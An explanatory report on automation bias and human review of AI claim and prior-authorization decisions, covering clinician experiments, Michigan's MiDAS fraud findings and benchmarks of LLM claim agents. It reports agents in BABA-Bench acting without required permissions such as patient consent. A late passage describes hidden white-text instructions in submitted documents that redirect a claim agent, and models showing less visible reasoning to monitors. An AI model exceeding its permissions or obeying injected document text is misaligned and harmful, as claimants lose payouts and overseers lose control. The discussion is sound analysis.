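Suppose the software is wrong 10% of the time, and a reviewer catches 20% of its errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct recommendations. The reviewer then overrides 2.9% of all recommendations, 2% correctly and 0.9% wrongly. A perfect reviewer would have the same override rate if the software were wrong 2.9% of the time, and so would a reviewer who overrides 2.9% of recommendations at random. The table shows what happens to 10,000 recommendations in each case.

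| Reviewer | Software's errors | Errors corrected | Good recommendations changed | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches one error in five | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 2.9% | 890 |
| Catches every error | 290 | 290 | 0 | 2.9% | 0 |
| Changes decisions at random | 1,000 | 29 | 261 | 2.9% | 1,232 |

A low override rate could mean that an insurer's software is accurate or that its doctors are rubber-stamping the software's decisions. A high rate is no more informative, because a reviewer who changed a fifth of all decisions at random would look very independent but would mostly add mistakes.

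Review reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if *e·c* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that they mistakenly change. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, *c* must be more than 9 times *f*. If it is wrong 2% of the time, *c* must be more than 49 times *f*. Reducing the total through review therefore becomes harder as the software gets more accurate.

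This comparison counts both kinds of mistake equally, which may not be appropriate for denials. A patient may go without care if the reviewer misses a wrongful denial, while mistakenly reversing a correct one means the insurer pays for care it didn't have to cover. Anyone who thinks missing a wrongful denial is worse should accept some mistaken reversals to catch more wrongful denials.

### Doctors who received flawed advice

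*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that research on automation bias distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A medical director who signs a draft denial that misreads the policy makes an error of commission. If the draft leaves out an infected wound and the director never looks for one, that is an error of omission. Most of the experiments below concern errors of commission.

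In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Their randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave each doctor 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) as well as ordinary references. Half of the doctors got error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

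The doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

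These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the three flawed cases account for the whole gap, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, though it clearly did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice.

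An earlier experiment came closer to measuring how often reviewers catch a machine's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

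| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If only senior doctors could sign denials, they would probably catch more errors but still miss many. However, the suggestions were simulated, and hospitals would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. It is hard to predict how rarer errors would affect radiologists, who might trust a more accurate product even more or notice its few mistakes more easily.

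*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found a much lower figure, partly because it measured something else. Medical experts made estimates that fell above or below a 25% threshold and could revise them after seeing the AI's advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with it. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the 7% isn't the chance of giving in to wrong advice. Like the override rate, it depends on how often the machine is wrong.

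### Citations that make a wrong answer look right

A claim agent that drafts a denial may cite the policy and the patient's chart, which should make its work easier to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors respond to such citations. The researchers built CORA, which searches medical guidelines and textbooks, answers a question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

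CORA helped on average, raising the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

No source could really have established a wrong answer, but the researchers suggest that a source can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that decides the question. Something similar could easily happen with a claim. A draft might quote a clause that covers therapy at home when home is a safe setting, and cite a note that the patient lives with her husband. Both citations would be accurate, and the reviewer might sign without learning that the husband uses a wheelchair.

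This result is based on only 23 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 8 of 23 is 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so doctors who were already unsure of their own answer may have been quicker to see support for CORA's answer. The difference between the two groups is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the experiment can't show how much of it the citations caused.

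### Whether the reviewer improves on the software

Chanda and colleagues' counts are enough to calculate all three quantities in the formula. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (*e* = 12.5%). The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the doctors ended with a wrong answer in 67 of them (*f* = 10%), mostly because they stuck to a mistake of their own. To improve on CORA alone, the doctors would have had to catch errors at more than 7 times the rate at which they introduced them, and the actual ratio was about 3. CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the doctors who used it.

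*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a trial with 70 American doctors. Doctors using ordinary references scored 75% on average, doctors working with a customized GPT-4 scored 82% to 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the AI alone and the doctors working with it was small enough to be due to chance. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, though the evidence was highly uncertain. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that also found no advantage for teams of doctors and AI over medical AI alone. The magazine adds that people, especially highly trained ones, often make the opposite error to automation bias and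 reject good advice from an algorithm.

An insurer that cited these results as evidence that human review of denials is a waste of time would be relying on trials in which the AI had complete written cases with an agreed answer and only had to find that answer. An insurer's software may have an incomplete file, or it may predict something other than what the law requires the insurer to decide, such as how long a patient will stay, based on similar patients. The trials also counted every mistake equally. With CORA's numbers, the doctors introduced about 2.2 errors for each one they caught. If the same rates applied to denials, review would still be worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrongful denial is at least three times as bad as an unnecessary payment.

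The models in these trials are also weaker than today's. Better models make fewer errors, which lowers *e*, but people don't necessarily catch a larger share of the remaining errors, which may well be the most convincing ones.

### Michigan's false fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment system provides a rough real-world comparison between decisions made with and without people. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud by people who had received unemployment benefits. MiDAS compared their claims with employers' wage reports, sent a questionnaire when the two didn't match, and applied fixed rules called logic trees. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains that the program treated anyone who failed to reply within 10 or 14 days as having deliberately committed fraud,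 although it could not determine intent. The agency demanded $34,475 from one woman, Patti Jo Cahoo, including a $28,380 penalty.

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a partial review in 2016. The state examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93% applied to cases handled only by computer, and that about 44% of cases with some staff involvement were reversed. The agency finished its review in August 2017 and published more complete figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

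| Who handled the original case | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The final figure for computer-only cases is therefore 85%, though the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still gave 93% in an explainer on the $20 million settlement that followed.

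Investigators may not be the reason the error rate was about half as high in the cases they handled. The agency did not send them cases at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. If 44% of the accusations it sent them were wrong to begin with, the investigators may have caught no errors. If 85% were wrong, as in the other group, and the investigators never cleared a guilty person, they must have caught about 86% of the false accusations to bring the share down to 44%. The review's figures can't show which happened because they cover only people the agency penalized, which excludes anyone an investigator cleared. The review also left out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved through appeals.

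The court's account makes the optimistic interpretation harder to believe. Staff could make fraud determinations themselves, but they used the same logic trees as the software, including the rule that silence meant fraud. A consulting firm had also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", and to require a manager's approval for any decision that departed from the system's recommendation. Such a rule makes it more work for an employee to disagree with the software than to agree with it, though the court's opinion doesn't establish whether the agency adopted it.

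It is also not always clear which cases a person handled. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud determinations against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the computer records show changes made within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and marked "batch", which indicates an automatic step.

A reversal could also mean different things. In most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, which could make it look as though the person had worked while claiming benefits. The US Department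 of Labor later disallowed this method. An investigator who carefully followed the agency's policy would have made the same mistake as the computer. Another 15% of the reversals depended on information the agency got only later.

The comparison therefore can't be used to calculate a catch rate, but it shows that involving a person was not enough to prevent wrong fraud findings. The agency reversed almost 10,000 findings that an investigator had handled. Michigan has since banned fraud determinations based "solely" on discrepancies that a computer identifies, but many of those findings might have been allowed under that rule because an investigator had handled them.

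### Ben Green's argument against relying on human oversight

A requirement for human review could make matters worse if it leads people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes this case in detail. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has five steps:

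- Governments permit algorithms in high-stakes decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
- People can't reliably provide that oversight. They defer to wrong recommendations, and when they override the algorithm they often make the decision worse.
- The algorithm's errors and biases therefore continue to harm people.
- The promise of oversight still reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that they should have fixed or rejected.
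- When harm occurs, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who made the final decision.

Green concludes that requiring oversight can legitimize a flawed system without making it safer. In one of his examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In another, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the concerns about its accuracy.

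The experiments considerably support the claim that people do not reliably catch a machine's errors, but people do catch some. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the dermatologists almost always rejected CORA's wrong answers when its citations looked weak. A reviewer who caught only a third of wrongful denials would be a poor safeguard but would still make a great difference to the patients in that third.

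The claim about reassurance is harder to test, because it depends on what would have happened without the requirement. Green mainly discusses public agencies, which may need political approval to adopt an algorithm, whereas private insurers usually don't. Cigna developed PxDx more than a decade before states began passing laws on AI in claims, so those laws probably didn't encourage insurers to automate. The argument applies better to WISeR, a new public program that CMS has defended partly by pointing to the clinicians who review every refusal. It also fits insurers' public statements fairly well, since UnitedHealth and Humana both answered criticism of their software by saying that doctors make the denials.

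The insurance cases fit the step about blame less well. The patients are suing Cigna and UnitedHealth, not the doctors who signed the denials. Their surviving claims depend on promises that people would make the decisions, and without those promises some of the patients would have had no case. A requirement for human review can therefore make a company more accountable, if a court is willing to examine what the reviewer actually did.

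Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show in experiments that people can oversee it, and get public approval before they adopt it. He doesn't propose to let algorithms decide alone. He also criticizes official guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, he argues, the agency should fix it or stop using it. The override formula suggests another problem with such guidance, because reviewers can reach any required override rate by changing good decisions.

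### Conditions under which review improves

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation is one of the most promising remedies for overreliance. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite earlier research in which this approach reduced overreliance or improved joint decisions. The recent trials with doctors are less encouraging. Chanda and colleagues had every doctor answer first, but the doctors still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

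Everett and colleagues tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. But the researchers did not plant errors, and the AI was usually right, so its influence usually helped. This trial therefore can't show which order protects better against wrong advice.

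The same trial found that a doctor's opinion can also influence the AI's. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyze each case independently before it considered the doctor's opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% when it hadn't. If an insurer gives its software a doctor's tentative denial before asking for a second opinion, the software's agreement is weak evidence that the denial is right.

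More time may not stop reviewers from abandoning correct judgments, but it may make the resulting errors smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned a correct judgment about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger under pressure. There were only 38 such cases, too few for a firm conclusion. None of this research covers reviews as short as the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent an average of 10 to 12 minutes on a case.

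The effect of holding reviewers accountable seems to depend on how and when it is done. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned doctors in China to four groups and analyzed the results of 96 of them, 24 in each group. The doctors diagnosed ten cases. After each initial answer, they saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if they disagreed with the AI. The groups differed only in what the system told them about responsibility.

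| What the system told the doctors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (control group) | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. Doctors who shared responsibility were less accurate, which could be due to chance, but their confidence was also significantly less well matched to whether they were right. If this carries over to insurance, putting a medical director's name on the denial letter will not by itself make the director more careful.

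The reminders worked much better, but they appear only when the doctor disagrees with the AI, so a doctor who makes the same mistake as the AI doesn't get one. Doctors who got reminders also changed their answers more often than the control group, so part of the improvement may come from following good advice. The main results don't show how many wrong recommendations the doctors caught. Liu and Wu warn that people may start to ignore the reminders over time.

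*Trusting the Tool* summarizes research showing that explanations can increase overreliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact line in a chart makes a fact in a draft denial easier to check, but finding a fact that the draft left out may take as long as reviewing the case from the beginning.

Feedback should help too, since people can hardly learn when to distrust software if they never find out when it was wrong. These trials provide little evidence on this. Chanda and colleagues, for example, never told the doctors whether CORA's answers were correct. Insurers' reviewers may also get little feedback, since few patients appeal and someone else decides those appeals.

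### From the laboratory to reviewers with quotas

Doctors in these experiments had little reason to agree with the AI unless they thought it was right. Everett and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, describes the conditions in unusual detail. The researchers paid each participant $100 or $199 for a one-hour session, told them to put quality ahead of quantity, warned them that the AI could be wrong and encouraged them to challenge it. Reviewers at an insurer may instead face a scorecard for speed or a target like naviHealth's 1%. Under that pressure, they probably catch a smaller share of the AI's errors than the doctors did, although none of these trials tested this.

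Errors were also unusually common in some of the experiments. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and for half of one group's cases in Pakistan. A medical director who has signed 500 correct drafts in a row has much less reason to examine the next one closely. Long use of AI may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. Medical Economics mentions evidence of this among endoscopists who had worked with it.

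Other differences favor the insurers' reviewers. Diagnosing a patient from a written case is hard, and a doctor who is unsure may reasonably defer to a model that does it well. Checking whether a chart meets written criteria is often easier, especially for someone who uses the same criteria every day. The physicians at Cohere Health in Texas may have changed many of the initial results, though it isn't clear how many changes resulted from new documents.

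Doctors may also rely on AI less in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, tested whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. The researchers found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic, but those doctors could see and question their patients. A medical director usually has only the file, and if the software has summarized it, the director may be checking the software's conclusion against a summary written by the same software.

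## What LLM claim agents do and how reliably

A claim agent can prepare a complete case for a reviewer, with a summary of the file, the applicable policy terms, the amount to pay and a draft letter. Insurers already use agents for small property claims and language models to approve requests for care, though they say people handle the refusals. In one detailed public test, the best language model judged individual conditions of a claim correctly about 95% of the time but got every condition right in only 37% of cases.

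### One claim, from the file to the letter

Suppose a man breaks his wrist in a supervised climbing lesson three weeks after buying a medical policy, and claims 24,000 yuan. The policy has a 30-day waiting period that doesn't apply to accidents, and it excludes climbing injuries except those from supervised lessons. The climbing lesson is made up, but the logic and sums come from an example in *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of language models on insurance claims by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities.

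The agent first reads the file, which might contain a scanned hospital bill, a doctor's notes, the claim form and a phone call transcript. It then extracts facts such as the date of the accident. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for injury claims that does this for each document and then for the claim as a whole. To limit invented facts, the prototype restricts many answers to fixed values and requires the model to cite evidence for each one. It also scores the model's confidence and checks that the amounts are consistent. The researchers warn that these measures "cannot fully prevent coherent-but-incorrect extractions". For example, the agent could accurately cite the date on a hospital bill but mistake it for the date of the accident.

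Next, the agent looks for the policy terms that apply, and an exclusion may be many pages from its exception. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) presents a method for medical policies that finds the relevant wording, turns it into explicit facts and rules, and applies the rules with ordinary logic. Hassanzadeh works at Optum AI, part of UnitedHealth Group. The method gives human reviewers a rationale they can audit, and it cut the cost of running the model by 44%.

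The agent then judges each condition true or false. It decides whether the policy was in force, and whether the injury happened during the waiting period and, if so, was an accident. For the exclusion alone, it must decide whether the man was climbing, whether climbing caused the loss, whether the exclusion is legally valid, and whether an exception applies. If nothing in the file shows that an instructor was present, the agent should ask for a document instead of assuming an answer.

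If the claim qualifies, the agent calculates the payout. The policy doesn't cover 2,000 yuan of the bill, and the man has already received 10,000 from another source, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, for a total of 7,000 yuan. The agent then drafts the letter and either sends it or passes the case to a person.

The table shows what the man would receive if the agent made one mistake along the way.

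| Agent's mistake | Payment in yuan |
|---|---|
| None | 7,000 |
| Misses that the waiting period doesn't apply to accidents | 0 |
| Overlooks the 10,000 he has already received | 17,000 |
| Pays half of the whole 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Gets the date wrong and concludes that the waiting period was over | 7,000 |

In the last row, the man gets the right amount for a wrong reason. Nobody who checked only the payment would notice.

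### What insurers let the software decide

The German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to A$500 for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents working on one claim. A planner starts the process, and a second agent oversees data security. Three more check that the policy covers spoiled food, confirm that a storm hit the area, and look for signs of fraud. A sixth calculates the payment. The last one summarizes the others' decisions and passes the case to an employee, less than five minutes after the customer filed the claim. Allianz calls this "agentic AI" but doesn't name the models it uses.

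On that page, an executive says that payout decisions are "never automated". A later Allianz account, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, says more narrowly that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. In both accounts a person handles refusals, but it is unclear whether an employee still approves every payment.

Allianz goes further in its German pet insurance, where it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. The system extracts details from invoices, compares them with the policy and sends uncertain cases to staff. Allianz's general principles define human oversight as monitoring of an AI system by designated people who can intervene. The company therefore uses "human-in-the-loop" both for an employee who decides each claim and for one who monitors a system that decides many claims.

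WNS-HealthHelp, which reviews prior authorization requests for health insurers, uses Florence, a language model system from Anterior. WNS-HealthHelp's case study, *Removing Inefficiencies During Prior Authorization Using an AI-Enabled Clinical Reasoning Engine* (2025), explains that Florence turns medical necessity guidelines into decision trees and compares each request with them. It approves a request immediately if its confidence is high and otherwise sends it to a clinician. Preliminary data suggested that it approved about 75% of requests immediately. The case study does not name the insurer, but another from WNS-HealthHelp names Geisinger Health Plan as a user and reports a 76% reduction in approvals that need human review.

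The company puts Florence's accuracy at 99.24%. But reviewers had ultimately approved more than 95% of requests before the software arrived, so a program that approved everything would have matched their decisions that often. It would be more useful to know how often Florence approves requests that clinicians would have refused, and whether clinicians refuse the right ones among those it refers to them.

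Automatic approval also changes the mix of requests that clinicians review. If 50 of every 1,000 requests should be refused and Florence correctly approves 750 of the others, the clinicians receive the remaining 250, of which one in five should be refused, compared with one in 20 before. A clinician could easily start to treat the referral itself as evidence against the patient.

Executives at Anterior and its partner Stellarus say that licensed clinicians make all final determinations in a newer joint project, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Anterior, Stellarus enter strategic partnership to speed up AI-driven prior authorizations*. This differs from the automatic approvals at WNS-HealthHelp, so either the new project works differently or the executives are referring only to denials.

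Vendors are also moving on to harder claims. CLARA Analytics launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex injury and workers' compensation claims, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026). Allianz is developing agents with the AI company Anthropic to handle car and health claims from the first documents through processing. Allianz says employees will take over, especially in sensitive or very complex cases.

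### InsClaimBench: six models and 3,780 claims

The companies mostly publish figures on speed and the share of work they have automated. InsClaimBench measures errors at each stage of a decision. It has 1,265 car claims, 1,250 property claims and 1,265 health claims, grouped into 375 families. Each family contains an original claim and several variants in which the researchers changed selected facts to reverse one judgment.

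Claims experts and language models extracted rules from policies, laws and the experts' knowledge. Experts then defined how the answers to those rules determine whether the insurer pays and how much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote claim files to fit these rules, so the researchers knew the right answer to every rule in advance.

In separate requests, the six models judged each rule, then answered three broader questions (whether the claim was eligible, whether the event and its cause qualified, and whether coverage or an exclusion applied), and then decided whether the insurer should pay. If a model decided that the insurer should pay, it was asked for the amount in another request. An amount counted as correct only if it was within 1 yuan or 0.01% of the right one, whichever was greater.

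| Model | Single rules right | All rules in a case right | Decision to pay right | Decision and amount right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 36.9% | 80.1% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.6% | 32.0% | 79.3% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.1% | 26.5% | 77.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 91.9% | 26.4% | 76.6% | 64.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3% | 14.7% | 80.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.5% | 15.0% | 74.2% | 47.5% |

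Kimi K2.6 ranked first at deciding whether to pay a claim but fifth when the amount also had to be right. An insurer that tested only the yes-or-no decision could choose a model that often pays the wrong amount. Every model did worst on medical expense claims, where the models made the right decision 65% to 74% of the time.

### Why accurate steps still produce wrong cases

The benchmark contains 86,656 rule judgments, or about 23 per case. If a model gets each rule right with probability *p* and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* rules in a case right is:

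*pⁿ*

For GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.955 to the 23rd power is about 35%, close to the 36.9% it achieved. Even a model that was right on 99% of rules would make at least one mistake in about a fifth of cases. To get every rule right in 90% of cases, a model would need to be right on about 99.5% of rules.

Mistakes aren't always independent, though. The same calculation predicts that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would get all the rules right in only 4% of cases, but it got them all right in 26.5%. Its errors must cluster in certain cases, leaving more of the others free of mistakes. An insurer that knew which claims were affected could send those to people.

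Some errors cluster around particular rules. GPT-5.6 Sol was 95.5% accurate overall, but in property claims it was wrong 44% of the time about whether an expense fell under a contractual exclusion, which can decide whether the customer gets paid.

Depending on the model, 48% to 67% of cases had the right decision to pay but a wrong answer on at least one rule. Sometimes the mistake didn't affect the outcome, as with the wrong date in the climbing claim. The models also made each decision in a new request, without seeing their earlier answers, so a mistake on one rule couldn't carry over. Mistakes could carry over in a working agent that builds each step on the previous one.

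Conversely, in 5% of cases GPT-5.6 Sol judged every rule correctly but still made the wrong decision. An agent that used the model only to judge the rules, and ordinary code to combine those judgments, would avoid these errors, but it would still pass on any mistakes in the rules themselves.

The variants are relevant to appeals, where a patient may send one new document and expect the insurer to change its decision. When the changed fact should have reversed the answer to one of the three broader questions, models that had answered the original correctly got the new version wrong 29% to 40% of the time. Even when a model had judged all the changed rules correctly in both versions and calculated the original amount correctly, it got the new amount wrong in 9% to 19% of cases.

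### The comparison with experts and the limits of the test

Four claims experts worked through about 10% of the case families without seeing the answers. They judged 94.0% of the rules correctly, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol did on the full set, but made the right payout decision in 96.8% of cases and got the amount right in 96.3%. The experts seem to have been much better than the model at combining judgments about individual rules into a correct payout.

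The comparison somewhat favors the experts, however, because they had the rules and the calculation instructions, whereas the models decided whether to pay without the list of rules. The experts also reportedly got every rule right in 92.5% of cases, which is odd because their per-rule error rate would give about 24% if mistakes were independent. For both the 92.5% and the error rate to be correct, the experts would have had to get roughly four out of five rules wrong in the few cases where they made any mistake (assuming those cases had an average number of rules). That seems unlikely for careful professionals, so the payout figures are probably a safer basis for comparison.

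The claim files are synthetic and contain only text. Real files have blurry scans, missing pages and conflicting witness statements, so models may do worse on them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the cases and was also one of the models tested, which could have helped it. But when the researchers had a DeepSeek model write the cases instead, no model's payout accuracy changed by more than about one percentage point for any type of insurance.

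The models also had no tools and couldn't ask for a missing document, so the test measures their judgment rather than a complete agent's performance. None of the six was among the strongest models available in December 2026, and a newer model would probably score higher.

### Agents that have to do the whole job

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulation of 20 healthcare programs, with a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures and medical policy. In the utilization review tasks, the agent received a doctor's request, checked the plan's policy, did the work of both the nurse and the medical director, and issued a decision. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3% of these tasks correctly. It completed 28.0% of all the tasks in the benchmark, which also included submitting requests for doctors and planning patients' care.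 Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* reports that an agent with the newer Opus 4.8 has since set a record, so these scores are no longer the best available.

Agents performed much worse when the work was more like that of a real office. An agent using GPT-5.5 completed 32.0% of utilization reviews when it got them one at a time, but 2.7% when it had 25 in a single session, because it opened many cases at once and left most of them unfinished. When one agent acted for the doctor and another for the insurer, they completed none of the 23 requests correctly, mostly because the medical director's decision was never finished.

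The researchers also classified 5,886 failed attempts across all the tasks. Errors of clinical or procedural judgment accounted for 35.4%, omitted final steps for 23.3%, failures to follow policy, mostly from misreading its text, for 13.2%, and hallucinations for only 0.8%. A reviewer who only checks that the cited facts are in the file would miss many of these errors, because the agent often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

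More recent models do better but still take improper shortcuts. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulations based on real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care, such as a new walker. The software checks whether the agent has permission and evidence for each action. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcome in 81.6% of its attempts, but it did so while following all the rules in only 52.5%. Across 14 models, 921 attempts achieved the outcome, and 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule. The most common problem was acting without a required permission, such as the patient's consent.

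When the researchers gave two of the models a verified sequence of steps, one went from passing 29.8% of its attempts to 91.5%, and the other from 44.0% to 97.2%. This suggests that agents will be most reliable on routine claims for which an insurer has worked out the exact procedure, such as claims for spoiled food after a storm. A large handbook isn't enough, since the agents in χ-Bench had one and still failed most tasks.

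### Risks that the older tools did not have

Unlike PxDx and nH Predict, a claim agent gives reasons. Well-written reasons can make a weak case persuasive, and some of CORA's citations had that effect on the dermatology doctors.

Better models may make this problem harder to notice. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an insurance model trained by the Chinese company Ant Group had a hallucination rate of 0.6% on a standard test. Reviewers who rarely find a false citation may stop looking for omissions.

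An agent's written reasons may also differ from what produced its decision. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so the reasoning they do show is a weaker record of how they decided.

Claimants and other outsiders can try to manipulate an agent through the documents they submit. A dishonest repair shop could add a line to its estimate, in white type on a white page, instructing the model to treat every item as covered. Software that only compares codes would ignore the line, but a language model receives both the insurer's instructions and the estimate as text, and it may follow the shop's instruction instead of the insurer's. Hidden instructions could also hurt an honest claimant if the other driver's statement contained one telling the model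 to blame the claimant for the crash. An employee who read only the agent's summary would never see the hidden text. InsClaimBench doesn't measure this risk, because its variants change the facts of a claim and don't include documents written to manipulate the model.

A change to the model can affect every claim at once. Suppose an insurer has 200 adjusters who each handle 5,000 claims a year. If one adjuster starts misreading an exclusion for water damage, the mistake can affect up to 5,000 claims a year, but it can affect a million if an update introduces it in an agent that handles all the claims. Insurers worry about this when they cover other companies' AI. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) calls this accumulation risk, where one shared model causes many losses at the same time.

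An edit to the PxDx list also affected everyone, but anyone with access could compare the old list with the new one. Two language models can't be compared this way, and their overall accuracy may not show how they differ. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 both made the right payout decision in about 80% of InsClaimBench cases, but they differed in which rules they most often got wrong. An insurer that replaced one with the other might see the same overall accuracy even though different customers lost their claims.

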